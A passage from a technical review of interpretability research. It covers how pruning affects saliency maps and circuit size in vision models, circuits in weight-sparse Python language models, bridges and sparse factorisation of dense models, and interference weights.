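Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, removed up to 70% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. They measured how concentrated the network's maps of pixel importance were, on a scale from 0 (importance spread evenly over all pixels) to 1 (all of it on a few pixels). They also measured how quickly accuracy fell when they removed the highest-scoring pixels first.

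Light pruning, which removed 10 to 20% of the weights, made plain gradient maps more concentrated and better at finding important pixels. It also concentrated the maps from integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, but barely changed how well they found important pixels. Those maps got better at finding important pixels only beyond 30% pruning and were best at 50 to 70%. The headline finding that light pruning sharpens saliency maps therefore holds for both methods only if "sharper" means more concentrated.

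Heavy pruning may merge features, but the evidence is a visual inspection of one class, so it is suggestive at best. Suwal and colleagues cut images that the network classified as parachutes into patches and used a factorisation method to group the activations into ten concepts. In the dense network, the leading concepts were coloured canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards, parachute parts increasingly appeared in the same concept as water or unrelated textures, and at 70% most concepts were mixed or irrelevant.

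This result is also in tension with Frankle and Bau, whose network kept its concept-matching units after pruning removed over 80% of its weights. The two studies used different networks, numbers of classes and methods, since one counts single units and the other looks for groups of units that are active together. A network could keep its individual detectors while the groups became muddled, but nobody seems to have tested both on the same model.

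Cassano, Renzulli et al. (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of an attribution map falls inside the outline of the object. They found "sweet spots" where this score and accuracy improved together, at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50. One vision transformer had a partial sweet spot at 50%, and another had none. As accuracy fell at higher sparsity, the ResNets' scores held steady or rose, while the transformers' scores generally fell.

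This score is based on the assumption that a good explanation highlights the object. If a classifier recognised "ballplayer" by the chain-link fence, a map that correctly highlighted the fence would score low. Cassano and colleagues give an example of how the score can diverge from understanding. As they pruned ResNet-50, its prediction for a photograph of a fish changed from sturgeon to chameleon to Komodo dragon, and the maps increasingly emphasised the scales and the pattern of a net.

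Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, tested whether a pruned network's explanations match the original network's, not whether they are good explanations. They fitted a concept bottleneck to each pruned network and listed the three most heavily weighted concepts per class. For house sparrows, the original network's list was a grey breast, black upperparts and a brown body. With 23% of the weights left, it was a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant skin lesions, the list gained a feature with no clinical relevance to malignancy after pruning.

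Those networks had also become much less accurate. Accuracy on birds had already fallen from 84.8% to 48% with 28% of the weights left, so it is not surprising that the explanations changed. The result is weak evidence about the effects of pruning that preserves accuracy.

### A pruned vision transformer at five levels

None of these studies looked at circuits, and most of them compared a dense model with one that had been through both pruning and further training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) addressed both gaps. Its main model is DeiT-III, a vision transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens and was trained on ImageNet. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the model's weights with Wanda, or with magnitude pruning for comparison. Zhang then trained the remaining weights for two passes through the data, either on the labels or by distillation, which means imitating the dense model's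 predictions.

Fine-tuning changes a model even without pruning, so the control is a dense model that received the same training on labels. This training raised the dense model's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89 and lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6%. The models pruned with Wanda to 70% and 90% sparsity and trained on labels reached 80.4% and 61.5% accuracy, respectively.

Zhang compared the models at five levels, from the weights to the input:

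| Level | Measure | Dense | Dense, fine-tuned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap (higher is simpler) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Single units | Separation of classes (higher is simpler) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| SAE features | Separation of classes (higher is simpler) | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not measured |
| Class circuits | Percentage of nodes (lower is simpler) | 15.0 | see below | 15.8 | 15.8 |
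| Attribution maps | Gain over random order (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap measures how cleanly the units of an MLP block split into groups with strong connections within them and weak ones between them. Sparse networks are easier to split even if their zeros lie at random, so Zhang compares each network with copies with shuffled weights. Pruning to 70% doubled the gap, and pruning to 90% nearly quadrupled it. Most of the increase comes from the pattern of zeros. When Zhang kept the zeros in place in the copies and shuffled only the surviving weights, the gap at 70% was 0.33 rather than 0.54.

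A single unit's score is the probability that its activation correctly tells an image of a class from another image, so 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning alone lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.773, but with pruning it fell only to 0.791, so pruning apparently recovered some of the loss. Without the fine-tuning control, the fall to 0.791 would look like damage from pruning. In an older model, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score further than fine-tuning alone did, so the direction of pruning's effect does not generalise.

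Zhang tested attribution maps by removing pixels in order of importance and recording how the model's confidence fell. Confidence fell faster in pruned models, which normally indicates a better map, but it also fell faster when Zhang removed pixels in random order. The map's advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.14 and then 0.01 in pruned models, so the pruned models were more fragile and their maps were no better. The same problem could affect the improvement that Suwal and colleagues found, since they also compared how quickly different models lost accuracy as they removed pixels.

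### Making circuits comparable

In Zhang's study, a class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision on whether an image belongs to a given class. Each of the 12 blocks has 6,180 nodes, for a total of 74,160. The nodes include the outputs of layer normalisation, the parts of each attention head and the units of the MLP. Zhang adapted the learned masks of Gao and colleagues to find circuits for 100 classes, replacing every node outside the circuit with its mean.

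Circuit sizes from different models are hard to compare, because a search can find a small circuit that works differently from the model. Training the circuit to match the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, helps prevent this. When circuits in a 90%-pruned model were instead trained to match the true labels, they separated their class from the others 90.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the model itself.

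Layer normalisation creates another problem, which Jacob Drori had raised for the circuits of weight-sparse language models. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. For example, four channels with values 3, −3, 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24, so the last two become 0.45 and −0.45. If ablation replaces the first two with their average values, and both averages are 0, the standard deviation falls to 0.71 and the last two become 1.41 and −1.41. The remaining signal is now about three times stronger than in the full model, so a few nodes can produce an effect that would otherwise take many.

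Zhang fixes this by clamping the divisor in layer normalisation. The ablated model divides by its own standard deviation or the full model's on the same image, whichever is larger. In the example, it would divide by 2.24, and the two channels would stay at 0.45 and −0.45. The simpler method of always dividing by the full model's value can produce enormous numbers. This happens when the means inserted by ablation make some tokens' activations vary far more than normal, so that the original value is too small a divisor. When Zhang tried this method, nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes.

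The clamp affects the comparison because dense models benefit more from the amplification. Without it, circuit faithfulness drops from 0.78 to 0.63 in the dense model, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 in the 90%-pruned models. The pruned circuits then look smaller than the dense ones, by 0.18 percentage points of all nodes at 70% sparsity and 2.32 at 90%, although neither difference is statistically clear. The result that pruning does not shrink circuits therefore depends partly on accepting the clamp, which seems reasonable because an explanation of the full model shouldn't rely on signals stronger than the full model produces.

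The remaining safeguard is to compare circuits at equal faithfulness, since a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to be less accurate. Zhang measures faithfulness with Cohen's κ, which is (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Suppose a model predicts "alligator" for 10% of images and a useless circuit never does. The two agree on 90% of images, but chance agreement is also 90%, so κ is 0. For each class, Zhang finds the lowest κ among the models' circuits and trims the other circuits to the smallest size that still reaches it. For the American alligator, trimming reduced the dense circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

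### Pruned circuits are no smaller

In the dense model, a class circuit holds 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. The circuits of the four Wanda-pruned models are larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, roughly 420 to 620 nodes. In a separate comparison with the control, fine-tuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged circuits most, by 2.12 points.

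The circuits of different classes also overlap at least as much after pruning as before. In the dense model, the nodes shared by at least 90% of the class circuits amount to 17.7% of the average circuit's size. In the models trained on labels after pruning, they amount to 18.4% at 70% sparsity and 19.7% at 90% sparsity.

These results are stronger evidence against a benefit from pruning than for a harm. Ablation reduces accuracy more in pruned models than in the dense one. Replacing a random 10% of nodes with their means leaves the dense model with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned models with 50 to 55%, and the 90%-pruned models with 1 or 2%. Mean ablation could therefore make the pruned models' circuits look too large. When Zhang instead gave ablated nodes their activations from another image, the distilled 70%-pruned model still needed more nodes than the dense one, but the 90%-pruned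 model no longer clearly did. None of the alternative settings showed a statistically clear reduction in circuit size from pruning.

The absolute circuit sizes are less reliable than the differences between them. With a stronger penalty on nodes, the search found dense circuits that were equally faithful but about 7 percentage points smaller. So 11,100 nodes is well above the minimum needed for a decision, though the pruned circuits remained larger than the dense ones under every penalty Zhang tried.

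### Restoring the removed weights

Comparing circuit sizes means little if the circuits do not contain what the decision depends on. To test whether they do, Zhang pruned the model to 70% without recovery training and then restored some of the removed weights. For each class, the restored weights connected two nodes in that class's dense circuit. They made up about 4% of the weights in the model's blocks.

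Restoring the pruned weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Damage is the drop in the log-probability of the correct class, summed over the 100 classes. Restoring as many weights from other classes' circuits, from between random nodes, or from outside the circuit but in the same layers and with similar pruning scores undid at most 42%. Wanda damaged the American alligator class most. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, and restoring its own circuit brought it back to 92%.

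Zhang found that restoring a class's own circuit raised the share of other images given that label by only 0.1 percentage points, so the restored weights do not simply push the model towards the class on every image. Restoring some weights chosen by their gradients raised that share by 60 points or more. The best of five other ways to choose weights for a class undid about 65% of the damage.

The test supports the claim that the dense model's circuits include something necessary for predicting the class. Zhang did not repeat it on the circuits of pruned models, so in the size comparison it validates only the dense model's circuits.

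### Why fewer weights did not make decisions simpler

The pruned circuits have about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, which makes them look much simpler, but removing weights everywhere would shrink them by almost the same amount. For every 100 weights in the dense model, the average class circuit has 22.8 before pruning, 7.3 of the 30 left at 70% sparsity, and 2.5 of the 10 left at 90%. Its share of the network therefore rises only slightly, from 22.8% to 24.2% and then 24.9%.

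Pruning leaves each node with fewer connections, which should make it somewhat easier to trace where its inputs come from. But someone trying to understand the decision still has more than 11,000 nodes to interpret, and most of them serve other classes too.

Gao and colleagues found that language models kept sparse throughout training have circuits with about 16 times fewer edges than those of dense models. Zhang's pruned models also improve when measured by edge count, so the two results are less contradictory than they first appear.

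Still, sparse training and pruning could plausibly have different effects. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size, and Wanda ranks them by size times input. Neither ranking favours weights that keep classes apart. Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity constraint can organise a network's computation around the constraint, while pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Two passes of recovery training at a low learning rate are probably too little to reorganise it much. Frankle and Bau's rewound networks had far more opportunity to change and still gained no concept-matching units, but nobody has measured their circuits. A direct test would be to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which Zhang has not done.

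## Training language models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues worked with small language models rather than vision transformers, and imposed weight sparsity during training instead of after it. Their sparse models have much smaller circuits than dense ones, and the researchers traced a few of these circuits connection by connection. However, each sparse model is a new model, so explaining it does not directly explain the dense models people use. Gao and colleagues, and later researchers, therefore also looked for similar structure in existing dense models.

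The models follow the general design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. The training data is 35 billion tokens of Python code that two larger OpenAI models generated. Some of the code is simple and repetitive so that small models would learn circuits worth studying.

### Keeping only the largest weights

At each training step, the optimiser updates every weight. The training code then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero, so that every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero entries. The rule also applies to the biases and the table that converts tokens into channel values.

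A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again later in training. For example, a matrix might have four weights, of which only two can be nonzero. If an update produces 0.50, −0.03, 0.02 and −0.01, the last two are set to zero because they are smallest in magnitude. If the next update adds 0.01 to the second weight and 0.04 to the third, the values are 0.50, −0.02, 0.04 and 0, so the third weight stays nonzero and the second is set to zero. The network can therefore change which connections it uses as it learns, whereas pruning a finished network only selects from the connections that dense training produced.

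Training starts with no limit on the number of nonzero weights, L₀. The limit then falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models, until about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Because the decline is linear, the drop from 10% to 0.1% nonzero takes only the last tenth of this period. Sparser models need larger steps, so the learning rate includes a factor of 1/√L₀. Without this factor, lowering the limit gradually brought no benefit.

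With so few weights, many neurons lose their connections and stop doing anything. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving each neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights. They later had doubts about the rule, which worsens the loss and may preserve useless neurons.

The models also have mild activation sparsity. At the inputs and outputs of each block, and at the neurons and attention channels inside it, only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values pass through. The residual stream has no such limit. Some activation sparsity helped on top of weight sparsity, but too much gave a worse trade-off between loss and circuit size. As the weights became sparser, activations in the residual stream became more concentrated in a few channels, which suggests that weight sparsity produces some activation sparsity by itself.

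Two changes to the architecture make the circuits easier to read. The models use a version of layer normalisation that rescales without subtracting the mean, because subtracting it would turn a channel at zero into a nonzero one. They also have one dense component, a table that adds a fixed score for each possible next token given the current one. The table stores which tokens tend to follow which, leaving the sparse weights free for other things. It is large and dense but easy to understand.

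### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues find circuits using the learned masks described earlier, in which each node is on when its adjustable number τ is positive. This switch is a step function, so training replaces its slope with that of an S-shaped curve, whose slope is about 0.25 near zero.

Suppose a node has τ = −0.2, so it is off. If switching it on would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.01, and the penalty for keeping a node is 0.0001, the combined slope with respect to the switch is −0.0099. Multiplying by 0.25 gives a slope of about −0.0025 for τ, so gradient descent raises τ a little. After enough such steps, τ passes zero and the node switches on. If the node were useless, only the penalty would remain, and τ would gradually fall.

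Freezing most of the network often makes the circuit overconfident or underconfident. The procedure therefore also multiplies the final scores by one constant and adds another, choosing both to reduce the task loss. The measured circuit then includes a small adjustment that the original model doesn't contain, and Gao and colleagues say they are unsure whether this correction is justified in general.

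### Circuits about 16 times smaller

In each of the 20 tasks, the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it decides whether to open a file for reading or writing, based on the file's name. In another, it decides whether a loop continues with "in" or a colon, based on whether the loop began with "for" or "while". The usual target loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

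Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss on Python code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The circuits were necessary for the tasks, since ablating them while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and improved the pretraining loss.

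Part of the 16-fold difference could come from counting edges, since sparse models have fewer edges by design. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third, so the difference is probably not due only to counting edges. However, Drori also found that circuits extracted this way can misrepresent what the full model does.

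### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit as involving five residual channels, two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel.

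In the first of the circuit's two steps, two neurons in the earliest MLP respond to the token that opens the string. One neuron, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other, a quote classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

In the second step, an attention head in layer 10 carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, attends most to the tokens whose keys match, and copies a quantity called the value from them. Here the key comes from the quote detector and the value comes from the quote classifier. The query is nearly constant, so the head always attends most to quotation marks.

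Suppose, for example, that the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.94 when the opening mark is double and −0.94 when it is single. A positive output raises the score of the double mark and lowers that of the single mark, and a negative output does the reverse.

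Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all their training data, not just on this task. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant is therefore an approximation, but it preserves most of the query's effect on the loss.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 must serve other behaviours or have little effect. Because 41 edges are few enough to examine by hand, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit from the weights without knowing the task beforehand. That would differ from ordinary circuit extraction, which finds only the behaviours that researchers already have prompts for.

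### Counting brackets by averaging

A harder task is deciding whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one, while a list inside another list needs two. Gao and colleagues say they are reasonably confident in their account of how the model does this.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up to detect opening brackets. The head that contains this channel has a query close to zero, so it attends equally to all tokens so far and averages the detector's value over them. It writes the average to another channel, which serves as the model's estimate of nesting depth.

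A second head, in layer 4, turns this estimate into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, a learned score that draws attention away from the tokens and adds nothing to the output. When the estimated depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When it is high, attention goes to the tokens instead and the head promotes the double bracket.

To see the weakness in this method, suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, each token's score in the second head is 100 times the average, and the sink's score is 15:

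| Text so far | Average | Score per token | Attention not taken by the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list: 1 bracket in 10 tokens | 0.1 | 10 | 6% |
| Nested list: 2 brackets in 10 tokens | 0.2 | 20 | 99.9% |
| Long nested list: 2 brackets in 20 tokens | 0.1 | 10 | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but the problem follows directly from averaging. The circuit measures how common opening brackets are, not how many remain open, so it responds to a long nested list much as it does to a flat one.

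Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. This happened in the full model as well as in the extracted circuit. The errors followed the activation of the depth channel, as the explanation implies. The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

This is perhaps the best evidence in the paper that the circuits are useful, because the explanation correctly predicted a failure on inputs that nobody had used to build it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, but any model with limited ability might struggle with longer lists.

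The extraction was less tidy than for the quotation marks. Gao and colleagues removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled two nodes by hand to compensate. They acknowledge that rescaling can conceal superposition, so they checked one of the removed contributions by replacing it with a linear function of the part they kept. This replacement raised the loss on general code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution.

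### From single circuits to the rest of the network

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one attention head copies the name "current" onto the token that shows the variable's type. When the variable appears again, a second head finds the earlier token marked with that name and copies the type from it. This explanation is partial because the circuit does not separate completely into units with clear meanings.

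Counting all the edges attached to the main components of each circuit gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to find without knowing the task:

| Task | Main components | All their edges |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |

The bracket count leaves out 11 attention channels, 48 neurons and 1,217 edges from the parts that Gao and colleagues simplified away. They expect this circuit would be hard to trace from the weights alone. Each of the three tasks took about a day of a researcher's time. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple, so the average circuit is presumably harder.

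### Nodes that still do several jobs

Sparse training made only some nodes monosemantic. The clearest example is the output channel of the quote-closing head, which, across general Python code, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. But Gao and colleagues picked it out for its clarity, and only some of the other nodes in the same circuit have one consistent meaning outside the task. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models.

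They suggest two reasons. A small amount of superposition among a few nodes may be efficient, in which case sparse training will not remove it. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, whereas the largest sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

Other nodes have a clear meaning but more than two levels. One node in the bracket circuit takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, so that the model attends more to recent tokens. A full explanation of such a node must cover how strongly it responds as well as when. When Gao and colleagues forced every node in a circuit to take only two values, the circuits for many tasks still worked. Models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated this better, although sparser models had smaller circuits. A sparser model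 can therefore have fewer connections to trace but carry more information in the strength of each activation.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights rather than nodes, asking whether a single weight has a describable purpose. They set one weight in an MLP to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions meant to identify those places, for example by checking whether the token is "import" or "from".

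A good description should cover the places where the weight matters and no others. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies reduces the rise to 0.0001, the description recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places leaves a rise of 0.0009, those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, so it is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its score averages at least 0.75 on new text, reliably across ten samples, and the description applies to no more than half of all tokens.

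By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model were interpretable. The figure was 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The fairest comparison is between two story models that Drori trained with the same data and architecture, where the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

Weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which makes them harder to describe, but sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed the test. The percentages depend on which language model writes the descriptions, and they differed by up to about 30 points on a less strict version of the test, but the ranking of the four models never changed.

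One neuron responds mostly to numbers. "Detects digits" is an accurate label for it, but the descriptions of its nine nonzero input weights are more specific. Some concern one-digit numbers, while others concern two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that if zero weights count as trivially interpretable, most parameters of the sparse models have an explanation. This is true but not very informative, because missing connections don't make a network hard to understand. The more relevant figure is that at least 85% of the working weights did not pass. Some of these may have good explanations that a short function of nearby tokens cannot express, such as "this phrase refers to a person". The descriptions that did pass cover when a weight matters but not what it does.

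### Bridges to a dense model

Weight-sparse models take far more computation than equally capable dense models, so nobody expects to train the most capable models this way. Gao and colleagues hope to eventually build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also tested whether a sparse model could help explain an existing dense one.

Bridges, trained together with the sparse model, translate between its activations and the dense model's before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder and a linear decoder. The encoder converts dense activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values, and the decoder converts them back. A bridge has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are also the channels of a working language model.

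If dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse activations at position i in the stack of blocks, fᵢ is the encoder and gᵢ is the decoder, the first extra loss is

Σᵢ [ NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) ],

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. It makes each model's activations predictable from the other's.

The two models can have matching activations but use them differently, so training includes two further losses. For the first, the dense model runs up to position i, and the sparse model finishes the computation from the translated activations. For the second, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both losses penalise any difference between the resulting predictions and those of the original dense model. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of the two models, but eight blocks already give 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so Gao and colleagues use only those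 that switch once.

They then tried to change the dense model's behaviour using the sparse one. They chose a channel in the sparse circuit for a task and measured how its activation differed between two versions of a prompt. They multiplied this difference by the channel's weights in the bridge, scaled the result by a steering strength between 0 and 1, and changed the dense model's activations by that amount.

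The first test used a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, steering this channel towards its value for a single-quoted string sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, the model had to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". The chosen channel is strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. Steering it towards its "while True" value made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", though the effect was weaker than in the first test.

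The tests show that the bridge can find directions in the dense model that affect the intended behaviour, but the dense model may not compute the type of quotation mark in the same way as the sparse model, because many different computations could write to the same direction. The tests also cover only two channels, both chosen by hand, in two four-layer sparse models coupled to the same four-layer dense model. The results seem preliminary, as Gao and colleagues describe them.

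### Factoring a dense model's weights

Rewriting the dense weights themselves takes less compute. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Unlike pruning, which only deletes entries of W, this factorisation creates new units between the input and the output. Each unit reads from a few inputs through a column of A and writes to a few outputs through a row of B.

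For example, a unit with read weights (1, 2, 0, 1) and write weights (3, 0, 1) has five edges. On the input (1, 1, 5, 0), its activation is 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 3, and it adds (9, 0, 3) to the output. These five edges correspond to six nonzero entries in a dense matrix, since each of the three inputs the unit reads affects both outputs it writes to. If the unit's average activation is 1, mean ablation changes its contribution to (3, 0, 1) and does not change the other units' contributions.

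The method looks for the A and B that minimise

the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over typical inputs h,

with at most K nonzero entries in the two matrices together. No practical method solves this exactly, so the algorithm improves A with B fixed, then B with A fixed, and repeats. Typical inputs matter because a limited number of edges cannot reproduce W equally well in every direction. Yan and colleagues also tried a version that uses no data and just makes AB as close as possible to W. In a test with three quarters of the entries removed, it came closer to the original matrix (a relative error of 0.366, compared with 0.415), but the version with data better preserved what the model does. Wanda takes the size of inputs into account for a similar reason.

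The main comparison tests replacements for a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The main alternative to the sparse factors is a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates an MLP using a few active features at a time. At equal language-modelling loss, the sparse factors needed less than 1% as much data as the trained alternatives, and their circuits needed fewer edges to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity.

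Yan and colleagues also factored the same GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense matrices, in two different ways. The resulting circuits needed more edges, so the researchers conclude that sparse connections, rather than factoring itself, keep the circuits small. This is plausible, but the test somewhat favours sparse factorisation. A unit in a dense factorisation connects to nearly every input and output, so it has many edges even if only a few units matter.

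The most relevant experiment for comparison with sparse training replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small:

| Model | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, fine-tuned | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.88 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The small errors in each matrix added up, so the factored model was clearly worse at first. Fine-tuning changed the values of the nonzero entries but not their positions, and the model's loss then matched that of sparse training. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuit barely harmed that model's performance, while the factored model's circuits passed both tests.

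The experiment shows that someone who already has a dense model can get moderately sparse circuits from it with little compute. It does not show that factoring can replace the method of Gao and colleagues. The sparse-trained model kept about a third of its weights, compared with one in a thousand in their sparsest models. It also had no activation sparsity and was trained fairly briefly. The factored model, meanwhile, benefits from GPT-2's original training, which the token counts leave out.

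The meaning of the new units is less clear. Yan and colleagues examined six units that ranked highly in a number-comparison task, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, but they do not claim that units are monosemantic in general. The factorisation is also not unique. A different starting point, dataset or number of edges can give different units for the same matrix, so a unit may reflect how the algorithm divided the weights as much as how the model works.

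### Interference weights

The connections between a dense model's features would be misleading even if all the features were known. The features share a residual stream with far fewer channels than there are features, so a connection the model needs also creates unwanted ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

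The earlier colour example shows how they arise. A network that stores red, green and blue in two units and reads them back should connect each colour only to itself. The effective connection from one colour to another is the dot product of their directions, which is 1 for a colour with itself and −1/2 for any two different colours. So there are nine connections instead of three, and the six of −1/2 exist only because three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. Those six connections are why two colours present together came out at half strength.

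In this toy example the unwanted connections are smaller than the real ones, so one could remove them by size. Olah and colleagues built a somewhat more complex toy model in which the two kinds overlap in size, as they appear to do in real language models. They define interference either as the difference between the actual connections and those of an ideal model with room for every feature, or as the connections whose removal does not raise the loss. They express low confidence throughout their informal note, but they think interference may be the main obstacle to reading a model's circuits directly from its weights.

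In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these weights in a real transformer at Anthropic with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP, then wrote out every direct connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave 331 million virtual weights, so called because they are products of the model's actual weights.

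The largest virtual weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the outputs connects it to "utions". This weight affects the model's predictions when the text contains a word like ACETYLCHOLINE. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Someone who tried to find out what the model has learned by reading its largest weights would start with a connection that has no use.

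Turner and colleagues therefore score each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful one. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output, it is

½ · w² · average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability of that output.

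In a hypothetical example where the source is at 1, a weight of 3 towards an output with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of ½ × 9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards an output with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105, over 200 times as much. A large weight towards an implausible output hardly matters because other parts of the model outweigh it. In the real model, the connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved the correct continuation, "E", up to second place.

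The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss from 3.38 by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by their size raised the loss much more.

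This is only a limited simplification, because 15% of 331 million weights is still about 50 million, and the model began with 2.9 million. Better scoring probably won't reduce the number much. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, and for tens of per cent the benefit was statistically significant. A much smaller set could be enough if some loss of benefit is acceptable, since about 2.4% of the weights supply an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness. However, that estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage.

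Interference is only part of what makes this model look complicated. Turner and colleagues suspect that they described the model in terms of the wrong features, and that others might allow a much sparser description. For instance, features for whole languages or parts of speech could replace thousands of separate connections between tokens. Their transcoder also still has some polysemantic features.

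Another option is to train features to have sparse connections, instead of hoping to find such connections afterwards. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, trains transcoders for an existing dense model so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This applies the idea of weight-sparse training to the description of the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. The early results are moderately encouraging.

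## Whether the small circuits describe the whole model

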